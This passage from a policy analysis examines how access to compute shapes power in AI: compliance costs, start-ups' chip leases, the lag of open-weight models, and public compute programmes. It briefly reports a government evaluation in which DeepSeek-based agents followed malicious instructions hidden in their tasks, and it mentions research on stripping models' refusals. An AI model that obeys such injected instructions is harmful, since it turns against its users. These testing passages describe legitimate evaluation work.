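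The EU's AI Act offers less protection to small developers because its threshold for systemic risk depends on compute, not revenue. The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. Companies that adapt someone else's model get more relief. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they normally take on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

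The best-known estimates of compliance costs concern high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software. A 2021 study for the Commission put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, concluded that a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 and lose 40% of its profit. Researchers who had worked on the study replied that companies that already had a quality management system would pay much less.

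Neither figure is a good guide to the cost of testing a frontier model. But even the critics' figure is only about a tenth of the $5 million in the example, so the claim that safety laws shut out small developers needs better evidence than these estimates. Exempt companies may also face indirect costs. For example, a bank that gets an audit report from its largest AI supplier may start to demand one from every supplier.

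### A newcomer that rents its chips

Reflection AI shows how much a newcomer may have to spend on compute. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded the New York company in March 2024. In June 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month, from 1 July through 2029, for Nvidia GB300 chips at the Colossus 2 data centre, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). The payments total $6.3 billion over 42 months, a figure Forlini attributes to CNBC in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (2026). In July, Reflection signed a second contract, worth more than $1 billion through 2029, with the cloud company Nebius, which confirmed the deal (The Next Web, *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius*, 2026).

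A $5 million compliance bill would equal one day of Reflection's rent at Colossus 2. Nvidia's $800 million investment in Reflection would cover a little over five months. As with Anthropic's lease, the landlord trains competing models and either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice, in Reflection's case after the first three months. Reflection therefore initially committed to about six months' rent, or $900 million, rather than the full $6.3 billion, and was guaranteed chips for only about six months.

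Even with these two contracts, Reflection has much less compute than the leading developers. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, estimates that they give Reflection between 0.08 and 0.12 gigawatts. That is about 4% to 6% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

Reflection released the weights of its first model, Beam, on 16 October. Beam has 501 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active for each token. A Korean summary of the company's announcement, *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam* (2026), reports that Reflection used 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning. If a GB300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s and runs as efficiently as in the earlier estimate for Grok 4, that stage used

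10,500 × 2.5 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (2.4 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Reinforcement learning usually leaves more of a chip's capacity unused than ordinary training. But even at half this rate, one stage of Beam's training would exceed the EU threshold. So a two-year-old company could face the EU's heaviest duties for a model that is probably below California's compute threshold.

Despite all this computing, Beam scored below the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.8 Max on every test reported in Reflection's own comparison, and below the similarly sized DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on seven of nine. Reflection instead emphasises that Beam needs fewer tokens to finish a task. Meta had released a larger open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, the day before. Neither model matched the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents that work on a command line (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims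 to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Meta has far more chips than Reflection, so a shortage of compute can't fully explain why both models trailed.

Well-known researchers have less trouble getting chips because their talent and reputation attract cloud providers. When Jeff Dean and three other prominent AI researchers launched Discovery Loop in August 2026, Google became a founding investor and the company's cloud partner, according to FutureSearch. Safe Superintelligence, another new developer, gets most of its compute from Google's cloud. These new companies then depend on an established competitor for their compute.

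### How far behind open-weight models are

Someone who can't afford to train a model can still download an open-weight one. How much this limits the leading developers' power depends partly on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the earlier closed one. Epoch AI had previously found an average lag of three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025.

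Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, used a different index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He measured an open-weight model's lag by counting back to the day a public closed model first reached the same score. He found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on 3 December with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

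| What the researchers compared | Period | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks, Epoch AI's index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Many benchmarks, Artificial Analysis's index | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

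The furniture and hacking results come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Part of the variation comes from when the researchers measured the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag then grew by one day each day. If the next leading open-weight model came out 100 days later, also 64 days behind, the average lag over that period would be 64 + 50 = 114 days, or nearly four months.

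The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more. It also notes that closed developers keep some of their best models unreleased, so the true lag is probably longer than the average it reports. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a wider historical range of 6 to 18 months.

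Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked unusually high at launch. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). Newer closed models had come out in the meantime, and the tests in the index change between versions.

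Most customers can tolerate a lag of a few months, but a safety rule that relies on keeping a model private stops working once that lag has passed. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 could produce working attacks from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Z.ai, the model's developer, cannot withdraw the weights from people who use them this way.

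### How Chinese developers keep up

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's recorded AI compute at the end of 2025, yet they make most of the best open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute can make up the difference by inventing its own methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on answers from the leaders' models.

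Chinese developers have found ways to save compute, but so have their richer competitors. OpenAI and Google came up with many of the most important advances, helped by having the chips to test more ideas. The richer companies can also pay more for talent. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Copying is easier, especially once a leader has shown that something works. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several developers followed within months, some using several times less training compute. However, a new training run may take three months, and the leader keeps advancing during that time. Leaders can copy too, and open-weight developers make that easy by publishing their models.

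The strongest of the three explanations is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Distillation doesn't take much data. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But a distilled model can lose much of the original's ability if it is small. On competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

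Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several times over without closing it. A simple calculation shows that this would be enough to explain a lag of a few months. Suppose the leaders' training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms make each operation four times as useful, so their effective compute grows by a factor of r = 20. A developer whose effective compute is G times smaller then trails by

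ln G / ln r years.

A follower with the same algorithms and a tenth of the leader's compute has a G of 10 and a lag of 0.77 years, or about nine months. If distillation helps the follower as much as tripling its compute would, G falls to 3.3 and the lag to about five months. The calculation assumes that the follower can copy new algorithms immediately, which is too generous to the follower, but the result is close to what Epoch AI measured.

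Individual models also show that training compute and ability can be only loosely connected. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on Epoch AI's index, well inside the margin of error. Grok 4 used perhaps 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower.

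Chinese developers did not need unrecorded chips for a run of that size, though such chips may have helped. Ten thousand H100s could finish it in about 17 days at the speed assumed for Grok 4, and Chinese companies owned the equivalent of about a million H100s. Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad would matter more for experiments and serving customers, which take most of a developer's compute. One estimate put the number of smuggled chips at more than 100,000 in 2024, but there are no good figures for either source.

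The lag could still grow. American companies are building data centres faster, and leading developers can use their best models to speed up their research before anyone else can distil those models. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, the company behind the GLM models, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

### Access to a model and influence over norms

A start-up that fears losing access to Claude, as Windsurf did, can switch to an open-weight model for some of its work, because the model's developer can't withdraw access. Many customers had done so by July 2026, when Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models (Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026)). OpenRouter's rankings overstate the change, because most people who use Claude or ChatGPT don't go through OpenRouter.

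Running the best open-weight model is expensive, however. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, and activates about 104 billion of them for each token, according to 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Activating fewer weights saves computation, but the chips still have to hold all of them. At one byte per weight the model takes up 3 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs 38 chips, or five standard servers of eight. At $2.50 per chip-hour, those servers cost

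40 × $2.50 × 8,760 hours = $876,000 a year.

Storing the weights less precisely could halve this. Moonshot charges $10 per million tokens of output, so the same money would buy about 88 billion tokens, or 2,800 a second around the clock. A hospital that needs fewer would save money by using Moonshot's service or another host's. The host could then log and refuse the hospital's requests, much as a closed developer could. The hospital would still benefit from being able to change hosts and keep the same model, provided other hosts have spare chips. Spare chips may become harder to find, since Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimate that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while supply grows three- to fourfold.

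Customers also depend on developers continuing to publish weights. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but Meta later moved towards closed releases, then published Muse Spark Open. By April 2026 Alibaba was also showing signs of moving towards closed releases, while Baidu had moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. Nobody can recall weights that are already public, but those models fall behind newer ones. If the leading open-weight developers all stopped publishing weights today, a four-month lag behind the most advanced models would grow to sixteen months in a year.

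Popular open-weight models have not given their developers much say in American rules. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Reflection were not among the six companies that signed the White House Accord. A small company can run Kimi without paying Moonshot or asking anyone's permission, but that doesn't give it a part in deciding what an auditor should check.

Open-weight developers can nevertheless weaken other companies' safety rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its safeguards under a condition that an open-weight release with weak safeguards could meet. A developer in Beijing might therefore lead OpenAI to loosen its rules without taking part in the discussion. The developer's influence would come from the model's abilities and the decision to publish it. Chips would matter only because the developer needed enough of them to train the model.

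### When the barriers would fall

In *Who Wins AI?* (2026), Maximilian Gahntz, a fellow at Mozilla, describes four possible futures that depend on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build one. The table lists each scenario and what its capital requirement would likely mean for a new developer.

| Scenario | Models | Capital needed | Prospects for a new developer |
|---|---|---|---|
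| Generic AI | Interchangeable | Low | Easy to enter, hard to make much profit |
| Brent Crude AI | Interchangeable | High | Poor, since it pays heavily to sell what others sell |
| Specialized Frontiers | Different strengths in different fields | Low | Good for those with rare data or expertise |
| Big AI | The largest stay ahead | High | Poor without a hyperscaler's money |

Cheaper training alone therefore doesn't make entry attractive. In Generic AI, the costs on the right of the condition fall, but so does V, because customers can get nearly the same model elsewhere. Specialized Frontiers is the most promising for small developers, since a company with unusual medical or industrial data could charge for something its rivals can't easily copy. Companies that build applications do well wherever models become cheap and interchangeable, including Brent Crude AI, where they can choose between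 a few large suppliers.

The market in late 2026 has features of more than one scenario. Routine office work looks closest to Brent Crude AI, because several models can do it but few companies can afford to train one. Hacking and advanced research look more like Big AI, because customers there will pay for a six-month lead. A developer could keep its power over those customers even if it lost its power over customers who use AI for office work.

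Companies that supply chips and computing capacity benefit in all four scenarios. Even in the Generic AI scenario, European businesses would run their cheap models on hyperscalers' infrastructure. Gahntz therefore recommends measures that would help in almost any future, such as making it easier to switch cloud providers, using public purchasing to support alternative suppliers and attaching conditions to public spending on AI.

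## Barriers for universities and public bodies

Universities and government institutes mostly want to study AI models rather than sell them. Much of this work needs only a few chips and an open-weight model. But answering some questions requires more compute than any public programme has, and answering others requires a developer's permission or the legal power to proceed without it.

### The gap between companies and universities

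In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson described how the biggest AI projects had moved from universities to companies. Industry built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. About 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

By 2025 universities had almost stopped producing leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models from that year, using a list kept by Epoch AI. Companies built 87 of them, universities built one, and companies and universities built five together. Epoch AI chooses models partly because they advance the state of the art, so the list favours projects with a lot of compute.

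The gap between universities and companies is smaller in everyday research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on large general-purpose models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100, but a few projects used far more and raised the mean to 46. University researchers led more than three times as many papers as company researchers, and companies stood out only in the highest range of computing power. Actual GPU use was probably somewhat higher, since researchers behind 65 of 140 papers said they had used more GPUs than they reported.

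*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of academics in which a typical researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The paper also describes a growing gap among American universities. In the latest year of data, research spending at the 90th percentile of computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 25th percentile hardly changed. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of this research, made about 20% fewer new grants in 2025, although its total budget stayed the same.

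### Which questions four GPUs can answer

More chips do not guarantee more influential research. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied nearly 14,000 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among those from 2020 to 2023 that reported their hardware, the top fifth by computing power used 84% to 90% of the total computing power each year but received only 27% to 32% of the citations. After adjusting for topic and other factors, papers that used ten times as much computing power ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations on average.

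However, the study counted only completed papers, so it missed groups that gave up an experiment for lack of chips. Papers on AI agents, coding models and language modelling reported using the most computing power, and papers on grammar or sentiment analysis reported much less. Agents are among the systems that safety evaluators most need to understand, so a shortage of chips probably limits safety research more than the field as a whole.

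The formula C ≈ 6ND gives an idea of what a typical group can do. Retraining a model with 7 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

or about 45 minutes on four H100s at the speed assumed earlier for Grok 4. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would keep the same four chips busy for almost 200 years.

| Safety question | What it requires | Can a group with four H100s answer it? |
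|---|---|---|
| Do safety frameworks match practice in other risky industries? | Public documents and skilled readers | Yes |
| Can brief retraining remove a small model's refusals? | Open weights and a few chip-hours | Yes |
| Does the same happen in Kimi K3.1 Pro? | At least 38 H100s just to hold the model | No |
| Does removing dangerous training data work in a frontier model? | Two full training runs to compare | No |
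| How often do people misuse ChatGPT? | OpenAI's logs | No, and more chips would not help |

Small models can be poor substitutes for large ones because some dangerous abilities appear only in more capable models. Academics can study larger open-weight models if they can get the chips, but they depend on what developers publish. Hao and colleagues found that researchers used Meta's Llama models more than any others. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code. An outsider who has such a model's weights can study its behaviour but often cannot find out which part of its training caused that behaviour.

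Funding also influences which questions academics study. Allen and Taufer point out that academics who need grants for promotion have good reason to study what funders will pay for. A safety question that takes few chips to study may still go unanswered if working on it does not help anyone win a grant.

### What government AI institutes have

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the best-resourced government AI institutes. It reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to Britain's public AI computers. In October 2025 its parent department planned to give it £60 million a year from 2026 to 2030 (DSIT, 2025). A year later the government announced another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the institute spread the extra money over the three financial years to 2030, its total budget would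 be about £100 million a year.

The £66 million is far more than Cottier's estimate for testing new capabilities, but a tiny fraction of the cost of building frontier models. At $1.33 to the pound, it would have covered OpenAI's cloud bill for about two days in 2025.

The United States has a much smaller organisation. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the body that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre in November as "tiny", with no permanent leader. Its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

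| | Britain's AI Security Institute | US centre | EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £66 million in 2025/26 | Up to $10 million in 2024 | €9 million tender for outside evaluation work in 2025 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | "Tiny" | More than 125 in all roles in 2025 |
| Compute | Priority access to public supercomputers | Cloud servers for its 2025 tests of DeepSeek | Can buy evaluations from contractors |
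| Power over developers | Voluntary cooperation | Voluntary agreements | Can demand information and access, and the Commission can fine |

Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years and no power to compel developers.

In May 2024 a House of Commons committee expressed "major concern" that Britain's AI Security Institute could not get access to developers' future models, according to Research Professional News. The institute has since tested many unreleased models by agreement, but it cannot make a developer hand one over. Asked in 2025 about giving the institute statutory powers, a minister replied that specialist regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

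The institute also cannot stop a release. In a Commons debate recorded by Westminster Brief in May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said the institute's analysis had not prevented Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. More chips would not have changed that, because the institute has no legal authority and can only warn a company beforehand. Regulators can act against illegal images after they appear.

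### What public bodies can do on their own machines

A public body that runs an open-weight model itself can remove the safeguards, retrain the model, repeat a test next year on the same version and publish the results, all without anyone's permission. It can also run far more tests than an outside evaluator who depends on access from the developer. If it saw no failures in 3,000 runs, it could rule out failure rates above about 0.1%. An evaluator limited to 30 runs, also with no failures, could only rule out rates above about 10%.

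Running tests on public machines also lets an institute use classified information or keep its questions private so that developers cannot train on them. A developer that hosts a government's tests may see the prompts and learn which abilities worry officials. In July, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American centre, announced a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

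The American centre used this freedom in September 2025, when it ran downloaded DeepSeek models on its own cloud servers. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. DeepSeek had no chance to limit the tests or object to publication. The centre had a political interest in a poor result for a Chinese company, but anyone with enough chips can repeat the tests on the same weights.

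In the 2025 *Letter AI Security Institute*, Britain's technology secretary instructed the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". But more public computers would not remove the need for a developer's consent to test its unreleased closed models.

Public bodies also depend on companies for expertise. In October the American centre, by then called CAISSI, obtained a new benchmark for chemical risks through a partnership with the company Scale, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Such a test requires chemists and people who know how to question models. The AI Security Institute spent thousands of staff hours building its own test suites and evaluated 16 models in its first year.

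### Public compute programmes

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) provides computing time to researchers and teachers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the machines in NAIRR's initial pilot were equivalent to about 5,000 H100 chips. Most of these machines were available for only part of the year, and many were already in use for other scientific work. A 2026 presentation by the NAIRR Pilot lists five federally supported machines with a total of 1,360 H100-class chips, as well as older hardware.

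Britain's AI Research Resource consists mainly of Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equivalent to an H100, and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge. EuroHPC, a partnership of the EU and other states, runs supercomputers jointly with national centres. Its largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 H100-class chips, while MareNostrum 5, Leonardo and LUMI each have the equivalent of 4,000 to 5,000 H100s. EuroHPC also has 19 AI factories, which are centres that help researchers and companies use such machines. The table gives rough totals based on the chips' peak speeds.

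| Programme | H100-equivalents | Operator | Eligible users | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US NAIRR | About 5,000 in the initial pilot, mostly part-time | NSF, with centres in San Diego and Texas | US researchers and educators | Changing from a pilot to a permanent programme |
| UK AI Research Resource | About 6,300 | Universities of Bristol and Cambridge | Researchers, the AI Security Institute and selected start-ups | Running, with a large expansion planned |
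| EuroHPC's four largest machines | About 37,000 | EuroHPC and national centres | Researchers, public bodies and companies in participating countries | Running |
| EU gigafactories | None yet | Public-private groups | European researchers and companies | Bidding opened in July |
| CalCompute | None yet | A planned California consortium | Mainly public-interest researchers | Plan due by January 2027 |

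OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 280 times the British total. At the speed assumed earlier, its whole fleet could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in a little over eight days, while Britain's two machines would need more than six years. JUPITER could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 12 days, so Europe's public machines can train a model large enough to fall under the EU's heaviest duties. However, JUPITER's other users would have to stop work during the run.

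The British government plans to expand its AI Research Resource twentyfold in five years, according to Government Technology's *Compute roadmap to boost AI*. That would bring it to about 126,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of what OpenAI used in 2025. In Europe, another very large system, Alice Recoque, should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

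The gigafactories are Europe's attempt to reach the scale of the large companies. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU hopes to combine more than €10 billion of public money with €20 billion of private investment at up to seven sites. The European Commission originally envisaged about 100,000 advanced chips at each site. If all seven had that many chips like Nvidia's GB200, they would provide about 1.75 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly OpenAI's total for 2025. But €30 billion is about €43,000 per chip for hardware, buildings and everything else, so the sites may well have fewer. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion had been committed when bidding opened.

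NAIRR's future is more certain than it was a year ago, but it has gained little new computing capacity so far. Its pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to GovExec (2026). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September the NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre. The money pays for coordination, training and user support, not new chips. MeriTalk notes that senators have reintroduced a bill to establish NAIRR in law. California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. SB 53 ordered a plan for a public cloud but did not fund one.

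### Countries with little or no AI compute

Researchers at Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. Other countries can use AI through foreign services, but many of their people do not. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) cites a United Nations report that about 5% of people in many low-income countries use AI, compared with two-thirds or more in rich ones. Unreliable electricity and a lack of capital make large data centres impractical for many of these low-income countries.

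Dependence on imported chips can expose a country to political pressure. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups with different access to American AI chips, then withdrew it in May in favour of negotiating with countries separately. Ereli argues that countries now obtain chips partly through political alignment, citing the deals that the Gulf states made that month. A poor country has less to offer in these negotiations and might avoid opposing the US on AI rules for fear of losing access, though there is no good evidence yet that this fear has changed how any country votes.

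These countries' formal influence is greatest at the United Nations, where each state has one vote in the General Assembly. In August 2025 the Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on how to govern it. Countries without chips can use both to raise problems that matter to them, but neither can make binding rules for developers.

Smaller gatherings, such as the AI summits and the G7, have set much of the agenda. Ereli points out that they concentrated on safety risks and common regulatory standards, with little discussion of who has the means to build AI. Bachrach and Baratz would have called this agenda-setting, whether or not the organisers intended it. A government whose hospitals cannot get computing time may find no meeting that discusses its main problem.

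Patricia Gruver-Barr and Gordon LaForge have proposed an "AI Gavi", modelled on the alliance that finances vaccines for poor countries. It would pool money, infrastructure and data for countries that cannot secure them alone. Access to chips would not by itself give those countries a say in the rules. Gavi's board could be a model for giving them one, because governments of developing countries hold five of its 28 seats.

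A country without AI chips can still block an AI product. Indonesia blocked Grok in January 2026 because it had generated sexualised images, and restored access after the company behind it promised changes. Other governments were also pressing the company, so the promises can't be attributed to Indonesia alone. Indonesia's power came from its laws and the size of its market, and a country of a million people would lack a market that large.

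### Does public compute shift power over norms?

Supporters of public compute argue that independent researchers with enough chips can check companies' claims and study questions that companies neglect. The DeepSeek tests support the point about checking claims, for open-weight models. Working on a public machine also gives people skills they can later use at a regulator. These gains depend on who supplies the machines and who decides how to use them.

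Britain's public computers come from a partnership with Nvidia, Intel, Dell and HPE. A supplier can't easily take back a chip the government has bought, but it can influence the price and timing of the next purchase. Donated services leave the supplier with more control. One early NAIRR project, on energy-storage materials, used Nvidia's and Microsoft's clouds and OpenAI's models, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. NSF also announced that Voltage Park gave NAIRR a million H100 hours. The gift is generous but equals only about 114 chips running for a year, and Voltage Park decides whether to give more.

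Safety researchers can also come to depend on the companies whose models they study. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million of model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The credits let the lab use far more AI than it could otherwise afford. But if it found that one of these companies' models was helping people to make biological weapons, it would have to criticise a major donor. A contract that guaranteed the credits for several years, whatever the lab published, would reduce the pressure to withhold such findings.

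Whoever allocates computing time influences which questions get answered. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities used about three-quarters of the time on national academic computers between 2014 and 2023. Britain has offered state-backed start-ups up to a million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. A government can reasonably support its own companies this way, but those hours are then unavailable for safety research.

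Garrido-Merchán applies the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources to public compute. Ostrom found that in lasting arrangements, the people affected by the rules can usually help change them. NAIRR's operations centre will have a user forum and feedback channels, which will let users give their views but not vote. A public programme could go further by reserving a share of its computing time for safety research and letting a panel of users, including smaller universities, allocate it.

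Governments could also impose a duty of equal treatment on private owners of compute, as *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026) proposes. Such a duty could cover far more chips than any public programme owns, but it would not help a university group that can't afford the ordinary price.

With another $35 million a year, a government could rent about 1,600 H100s at $2.50 an hour each, equal to 0.09% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. Those chips would double the number available to 400 typical university research groups. The government could instead hire 100 specialists at $350,000 a year each, about what OpenAI or Anthropic pays a junior research scientist. That could roughly double the technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute.

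The chips may well be the better purchase for academic research as a whole. Legal access and expert staff would probably do more to influence which models companies release, because buying 1,600 chips, or even 16,000, would not provide access to a closed model. Access rights require legislation more than money, but they are of little use without staff who can design a test and recognise a misleading answer. Staff also need enough independence to publish what they find, and a larger computer would not give the American centre that independence.
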